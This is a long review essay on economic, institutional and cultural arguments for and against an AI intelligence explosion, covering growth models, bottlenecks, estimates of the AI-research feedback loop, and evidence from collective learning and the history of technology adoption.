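The threshold depends even more on what counts as research effort. Kremer assumed that technology in the leading economies grew by 2% a year while their population grew by 1%. If everyone is a potential inventor, these figures put the threshold at only 0.5. The estimate of 3.1 is higher because it is based on research spending, which grew much faster than population. It is the better figure for enhancing professional researchers. No one has measured the threshold for the science of improving minds, the field that matters most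 to enhancement. Research in that field might be as productive as chip design, or only as productive as research in the economy as a whole.

### Workers that a factory can produce

Kremer's feedback stopped because people had fewer children as they became richer. Companies avoid this limit if they can buy AI systems that do workers' jobs, because they can use rising output to buy more of these systems, which then produce more output and more ideas. The systems don't need to be more intelligent than the people they replace.

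Erdil and Besiroglu examine whether this would bring explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by at least 30% in a year. They start by observing that twice as many machines and workers should produce about twice as much, even with no new ideas. If the extra workers also have ideas, output more than doubles. Using the estimate from Bloom and colleagues, they find that growth would keep accelerating even if doubling the machines and workers raised output by only about 60%.

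That percentage is less demanding than critics suggest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls such results a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions. Growth eventually slows if returns to machines and AI workers are slightly below constant, and output races to infinity if they are slightly above. But Erdil and Besiroglu's model allows clearly diminishing returns to machines and workers, because new ideas compensate for them.

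Whether k is slightly above or below 1 also matters less over a few decades than it does for the eventual outcome. Suppose two economies both grow by 30% a year, one with k = 0.95 and the other with k = 1.05. By the time each is a thousand times larger, the first grows by about 21% a year and the second by about 42%. Growth is slowing in the first and accelerating toward infinity in the second, but either economy would have transformed the world. The critics' objection is stronger against the initial 30%, which still needs an explanation.

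Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how explosive growth might come from an increase in the number of workers alone, without any improvement in technology. They assume that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that software could match the brain's efficiency. At 2023 hardware prices, a digital worker would then cost about $15,000. If people saved and invested a fifth of output, which is ordinary for a rich country, output could grow by more than 30% a year.

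The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If a brain performs ten times as many operations, a digital worker costs $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produce. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to the original estimate in about eight years. The calculation also omits the cost of the robot bodies that digital workers would need to lay pipes or change bandages. And someone would have to buy the extra output. People might not want ten times as many ordinary goods, so a larger workforce would need to make better ones.

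Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against confidence in that figure. They consider regulation one of the better reasons for doubt but don't expect it to hold for decades. They cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers defeated the bans from the 1780s until Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. However, advanced chips are harder to smuggle in quantity than loom blueprints, and only a few companies can make them.

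### The tasks that remain

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added a different obstacle in 2017. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that in the 2017 model, automated research can bring faster growth or even a singularity, but nearly complete automation can also bring only moderate growth. The reason is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose machines make food, clothes and cars almost free, while nursing still takes as many hours as before. People then spend little on the cheap goods and most of their income on nursing. Further improvements in car factories hardly matter, and the economy grows about as fast as nursing improves.

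How much this limits growth depends on the share of tasks that people still have to do, f, and on how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others. Economists describe the second factor with a number, ρ, which is negative when tasks need one another and more negative when they need one another more. Erdil and Besiroglu work out what happens if the automated tasks become unlimited and everyone moves to the remaining ones. Output rises by a factor of

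f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

The table applies their formula to three cases.

| Tasks still done by people | Moderate bottlenecks (ρ = −1) | Severe bottlenecks (ρ = −2) | Every task needed in fixed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

Even in the last column, automating nine tasks in ten raises output tenfold, because ten times as many people can work on the tasks that remain. So bottlenecks don't prevent a very large gain. But each entry is a one-time increase in the level of output, and the growth rate depends on how long automation takes. A hundredfold increase means average growth of over 30% a year if it happens within 17 years, but less than 5% if it takes a century.

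The formula generously assumes that the automated tasks become unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimate that all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. The formula also assumes that displaced workers can change occupations, for example from accounting to nursing. Economists have estimated ρ mostly from how companies substitute ordinary machines for workers, which may be a poor guide to AI.

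Tasks that remain unautomated can also slow research. Benjamin Jones (2025), who also worked on the 2017 model, asks how far AI could speed up progress in fields from cancer treatment to software design. In his model, this depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The same improvement in intelligence can therefore transform one field but barely affect another.

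An economy-wide takeoff may depend more on automating production than on better thinking. In their review of the field, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all the work of production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

### Measuring the loop in AI research

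The laboratories' own figures for how much AI helps their staff are of little use for judging takeoff unless they are compared with a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues compared them with one in September 2026. Their threshold condition has the same form as the one for ψ, except that A stands for the efficiency of AI algorithms.

They estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and that the effort going into AI research also about triples. The threshold for ψ is therefore 1, meaning that when efficiency triples, the resulting better models must triple research effort. Based on the relation between computing power and model scores, tripling efficiency should add about seven points to Epoch's capabilities index, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

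The observed gain was smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's staff reported becoming about four times as productive with AI, or 9% more productive per point. At that rate, seven points would raise research effort about 1.9 times, but the loop needs a threefold increase to sustain itself. That makes ψ about 0.56, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. If the fourfold figure is too high, as Anthropic thinks, the loop is even weaker.

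This is the best available estimate, but changing one input reverses the result. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. If that progress came from tripling research effort, the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, and the reported 9% would exceed it. But if the staff's true gain was nearer 2.7-fold, as METR's trial would suggest, the result would fall just below the threshold again. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

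An average over 16 points may also hide a trend. If the staff went from twice to four times as productive during the last four of those points, the recent gain was about 19% a point, which is above the threshold even with the original inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because early models hardly helped researchers. It could fall later. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. How quickly the robot clears the lower branches is a poor guide to how it will do higher up.

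A self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI algorithms might still not cause explosive economic growth. Algorithms are comparatively easy to test, so AI might rapidly get better at improving them without getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Feedback loops outside the laboratory could also contribute to explosive growth. Revenue from better models buys more chips, and AI can speed up chip research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This suggests that the threshold for explosive growth is lower when several loops work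 together. The result is consistent with the estimate that the present loop is too weak, since software research has not been fully automated. The six-year figure depends on how well the model extrapolates to conditions nobody has observed.

### Whether a better mind is the same as more minds

In most of these models, research can speed up without limit if enough researchers work on it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join it, because they have to find, install and test an improvement before they can build on it. Adding researchers also doesn't increase output when they duplicate each other's work.

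Trammell proposes that the tools for dividing up work and combining the results limit how many researchers can be useful at once. Examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and accurate simulators, which let engineers test many changes in parallel. If these tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate. He still thinks an explosion is probable. To find out which case applies, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

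His objection applies much less to improving researchers than to adding more of them. The research equation treats the two alike because it multiplies q by L, so one researcher who is twice as good counts the same as two ordinary ones. But two researchers may duplicate each other's work, and a single better researcher avoids that problem. If such duplication makes λ 0.5 but doesn't reduce the gains from quality, the threshold for the American economy falls from 3.1 to about 1.6. Believers in enhancement would then have to claim only that each doubling of technology makes researchers about three times as good, instead of more than eight times.

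This is probably the best argument from the economic models for improving minds rather than multiplying them, although a better researcher still has to wait for experiments. The argument's strength depends on what Cunningham and colleagues call "the returns to intelligence", which they say economists understand poorly.

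## Institutional and collective accounts of progress

The returns to intelligence are hard to measure partly because nobody does research alone. A chemist depends on her teachers, her colleagues' results, instruments other people built, and laws that protect the money her employer invests. In most growth models these things are just part of a constant, but some economists and anthropologists think they explain most of human progress. If so, more intelligent minds would still need them, and might speed up progress much less than Good and Vinge expected.

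### Better rules for the same people

The economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", which include laws, contracts and customs. In 1989 he and the political scientist Barry Weingast compared records of English government borrowing before and after the revolution of 1688, which changed the country's rules by giving Parliament much more control over royal finances. Before then, kings had sometimes forced people to lend them money or stopped repaying their debts. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s. Lenders evidently trusted the new arrangement, and this improvement did not require people to become more intelligent.

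It is harder to show that the revolution made England richer. If it had made all property safer, private investors should have accepted lower returns too. The economist Gregory Clark looked for this in records of charity-owned land and found no change around 1688. He concluded that English property had been fairly safe since long before then.

Korea gives stronger evidence that rules affect income. When the United States and the Soviet Union divided the country in 1945, people on both sides had the same language and history and, as far as anyone knows, the same abilities. Most of the heavy industry was in the north. By the Bank of Korea's recent estimates, income per person is now about thirty times as high in the South. But South Korea grew so quickly by adopting techniques other countries had already invented, and its growth slowed as it caught up. Better institutions raised its level of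 income enormously, but this is much weaker evidence that new rules could speed up progress in countries that are already ahead.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, attributes progress in the leading countries to a feedback loop between science and craft. Engineers built steam engines before anyone understood them. In 1824 Sadi Carnot studied the engines and worked out what limits their efficiency, and later engineers used the science that grew out of his work to design better ones. This loop needed printing, travel and a custom of publishing results, but it didn't need each generation of engineers to be more intelligent than the last. It amplified a society's stock of useful knowledge, and a single cycle could take decades.

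### Learning from more people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), attributes human achievements mostly to what people learn from one another. In 2013, he, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues tested this idea on 100 students, who had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then pass on what they had learned. The students were split into two series of ten "generations", with five students in each generation. In one series, each student learned from a single member of the previous generation, and in the other from all five. By the tenth generation, the worst student with five teachers did better than the best student with one.

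The students in the two series were presumably about equally intelligent, so the difference was due to how many people they could learn from. However, they were only discovering features that the software's designers had put there, so the experiment shows that skills accumulate faster in a well-connected group, but not that such a group invents more.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They used ethnographic records to count the kinds of fishing tool in ten Pacific island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger societies had more kinds of tool, but Hawaii, with 250 times Malekula's population, had only about five and a half times as many. If that is typical, adding people to a society brings steeply diminishing returns, at least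 in fishing equipment.

### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosopher Magnus Vinding uses this kind of evidence to argue against the intelligence explosion. He points out that human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, and that some groups living then may have had brains 15% to 20% larger than today's average. In the same period, people went from stone tools to spacecraft. Vinding concludes that the growth was mostly in their tools and culture.

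He distinguishes two senses of "intelligence", an individual's cognitive ability and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes the second kind, which includes rocket factories and tracking stations as well as clever engineers. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) had similarly distinguished intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with aids such as technological artifacts.

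This distinction reveals a weakness in Good's argument. He compared his machine with "any man however clever", but no single person designs a modern computer. A machine slightly better than the best chip designer would be far less capable than the chip industry. Good's defenders can answer that the machine could run as thousands of copies, each doing a different job. These copies would replace the industry's designers, but not its factories or suppliers.

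The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's response for MIRI, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes it at length. Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a larger system, and that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence. He also pointed out that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. In his view, civilization has been improving itself recursively for a long time, and better brains would not change the pace any more than earlier inventions did.

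The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang agreed in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. *Until Its Time Comes*, a response to the essay, quotes his claim that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilization as a whole and not in individuals. One of Chiang's examples is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces very fast programs but is itself slow, because an older compiler translated it. If she has it translate its own code, the new copy will run fast. Repeating the step only produces the same program again, so any further improvement needs a new idea from a person.

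The compiler example shows that a program can work on itself without improving indefinitely. It applies less well to an AI system that does research, because such a system might supply the new idea. The example doesn't show whether the system could keep supplying new ones.

Vinding also appeals to growth rates. *The future of growth* (2017), an essay on his website, notes that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, yet its yearly growth has fallen from about 6% to about 3%. Before 1965, growth had almost always been faster after three doublings. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, so he would expect growth to have sped up by now if human cognition were the main constraint on it.

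The slowdown has other explanations. The fall in world population growth from about 2% a year to about 1% accounts for roughly a third of it, and in 1965 Japan and much of Europe were still catching up with the United States. Bottlenecks could also delay the benefits of automation. If an economy needs every task in fixed proportion, going from 90% to 99% automation raises output far more than automating the first half of all tasks, so a very large gain could still follow decades of disappointing growth.

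### What unchanged brains can show

The main reply to the historical argument is that a constant factor can still matter a great deal. Suppose a farm has had ten hectares for a century while fertilizer raised its harvest tenfold. The land didn't cause the increase, but another ten hectares would roughly double the harvest. Likewise, we can't infer from past progress with unchanged brains how much more people would have achieved with better ones.

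Differences between people provide some evidence, which Chollet used when he mentioned high IQs. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from his life about a mind with those advantages. This reply is good for machines but weaker for embryo selection, which would at first produce people within the existing range of intelligence. Chollet's observation suggests that their achievements would also be mostly within the existing range.

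Chollet wrote that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment. He guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only today's computers, and at most fivefold if today's researchers had computers a thousand times faster. Both figures are guesses, but it is hard to believe that researchers who thought that much faster would barely speed up progress.

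Yudkowsky also used his comparison between humans and chimpanzees to argue against Chollet. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, so Chollet's argument would seem to prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees.

Believers in collective learning answer this with a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. The results suggest that learning from others comes first and helps to produce humans' other cognitive advantages. They don't show that adults reason no better than apes, because two-year-olds are still developing.

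But the ability to learn from others is also a feature of the brain, so this is no evidence against large returns to better brains. Those returns took a long time to appear. People with roughly modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. An enhanced species that had to build its own culture might wait just as long, but enhanced people and AI systems wouldn't have to, because they can start from what others have already written down.

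Yudkowsky doubted that groups think very efficiently. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine badly. It is certainly evidence that an online forum combines them badly, but Kasparov also drew on a good deal of collective knowledge, because he had grown up in the Soviet chess system and studied the games of earlier masters.

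Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's claim that science has recently advanced at a steady pace despite growing effort. He blamed human bureaucracies for the lack of acceleration and expected a single unified mind to avoid the problem. In effect, he agreed with his critics that institutions limit progress but disagreed about whether a machine would need them.

### Slow adoption

Even a very good invention can take decades to raise productivity. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the computers of his day with electric motors. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half about two decades later.

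The early motors often did little good because of how factories used them. A steam engine had driven every machine in the building through shafts and belts, and many owners simply replaced the engine with one large motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. David estimated that the spread of these smaller motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Max More's 1998 argument about businesses and computers follows the same pattern.

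The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". *Lab vs. Life* quotes their conclusion that transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. A language model can pass the bar exam at the first stage, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

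*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answered critics in September 2025. It argued that adoption can be slow even if AI progress doesn't stall, and that counting users measures the wrong thing. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on a given day. The guide also noted that use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Some barriers to adoption are just inconvenient product designs, which companies can fix quickly.

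Surveys from 2026 allow a partial test. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* follows individual Americans, while *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey of firms. The table also includes an older estimate of working hours from Narayanan's slides. The share of adopting firms that use AI in more than three functions is calculated from Bonney and colleagues' finding that 57% use it in three or fewer.

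| Measure of adoption in the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or in private (May 2026) | 62% |
| Firms that use AI in at least one function, weighted by employment (winter 2025–26) | 32% |
| The same, counting every firm equally | 18% |
| Firms that use AI in more than three functions | about 8% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI (2024) | 0.5% to 3.5% |

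The share falls as the measure gets closer to how much work AI does, so both sides can cite figures that support their view. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, which is probably right for the first row. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about the lower rows. Only 2% of the AI-using firms that Bonney and colleagues studied had cut jobs because of AI, so few seem to have reorganized their work as drastically as the factories of the 1920s did.

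But AI has spread faster than electricity did, even on a strict measure. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power 17 years after Edison's power station opened. Generative AI may have reached 3.5% of working hours about two years after the release of ChatGPT, although the lower estimate is well below that. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) gives a likely reason. At one elite American college, 80% of students were using AI within two years, because they already had the devices and could use it free of charge. AI therefore avoids the delay for rewiring in David's history, but a hospital, unlike a student writing an essay, still has to reorganize its work.

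Unlike an electric motor, AI might also help plan the reorganization. For example, it could study a hospital's records and propose a new way of scheduling operations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports this as an argument for fast adoption, and gives delays from regulators, liability and public resistance as counterarguments. Help from AI shortens the planning but not necessarily the work of getting people to accept the plan, since surgeons may understand the new schedule and still refuse it.

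Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that the whole economy will change in a few months, but a weaker reason to doubt a rapid intelligence explosion inside AI laboratories. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also makes this distinction.

Narayanan replies that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades of testing. If so, slow adoption would slow the research too. This seems right for driving or nursing, where a system has to try things in the world and see what happens. It seems much less true of programming and mathematics, the skills AI research uses most, because a computer can check many of the answers. Slow adoption could still hold the laboratories back, because they need money from customers or patient investors to buy more chips.

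Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improving AI wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because a system can't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### An explosion of many minds

Some recent work accepts that intelligence is social and still expects an intelligence explosion. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect it to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, rather than from a single machine that makes itself godlike. They think earlier intelligence explosions, such as language and writing, joined existing minds into larger groups. A Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain didn't understand what the accounts did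 for the economy, but the system he worked in was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

These accounts' claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and not with the difficulty of the habitat, is open to dispute. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

Their newer evidence comes from AI. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering, and found that this reasoning often reads like a debate between people who question and correct one another. Encouraging this style improved the models' performance on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers also began to reason more like this without being prompted to.

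These results suggest that argument improves reasoning, but they don't show that the improvement requires many minds, because a single network writes every side of the argument. If one model can reason better by arguing with itself, then a single machine can have some of the benefits of a society, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Chollet's.

Evans and colleagues compare the growth they expect to that of a city, which suggests that a social explosion could also run away. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found that an American city with twice the population of another typically has about 2.4 times as many new patents, or 20% more per person. If a society of agents became more productive per member as it grew, and used its output to add members, k would be above 1. But inventive people tend to move to large cities, which may explain part of the pattern, and a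 lack of housing limits how far real cities can grow.

Machine minds could also develop their own institutions. An agent can already make copies of itself, give each a different part of a problem and combine the results. Evans and colleagues want designers to put as much effort into the rules for such groups as into the agents, and to define fixed roles like those of judge and jury. Engelbart hoped that organizations would learn to improve the way they improve, but people resist reorganization and need years to judge whether it worked. A company could reorganize a thousand agents every hour and keep whichever arrangement solved the most problems.

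This works best when the problems are digital and a computer can score the answers. Agents that need land, electricity or permission to test a drug would still have to deal with human institutions. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock forecasts in which AGI dissolves those institutions and leaves pure progress behind. Agents could study all existing property law very quickly, for example, but they would still have to persuade a legislature to change it.
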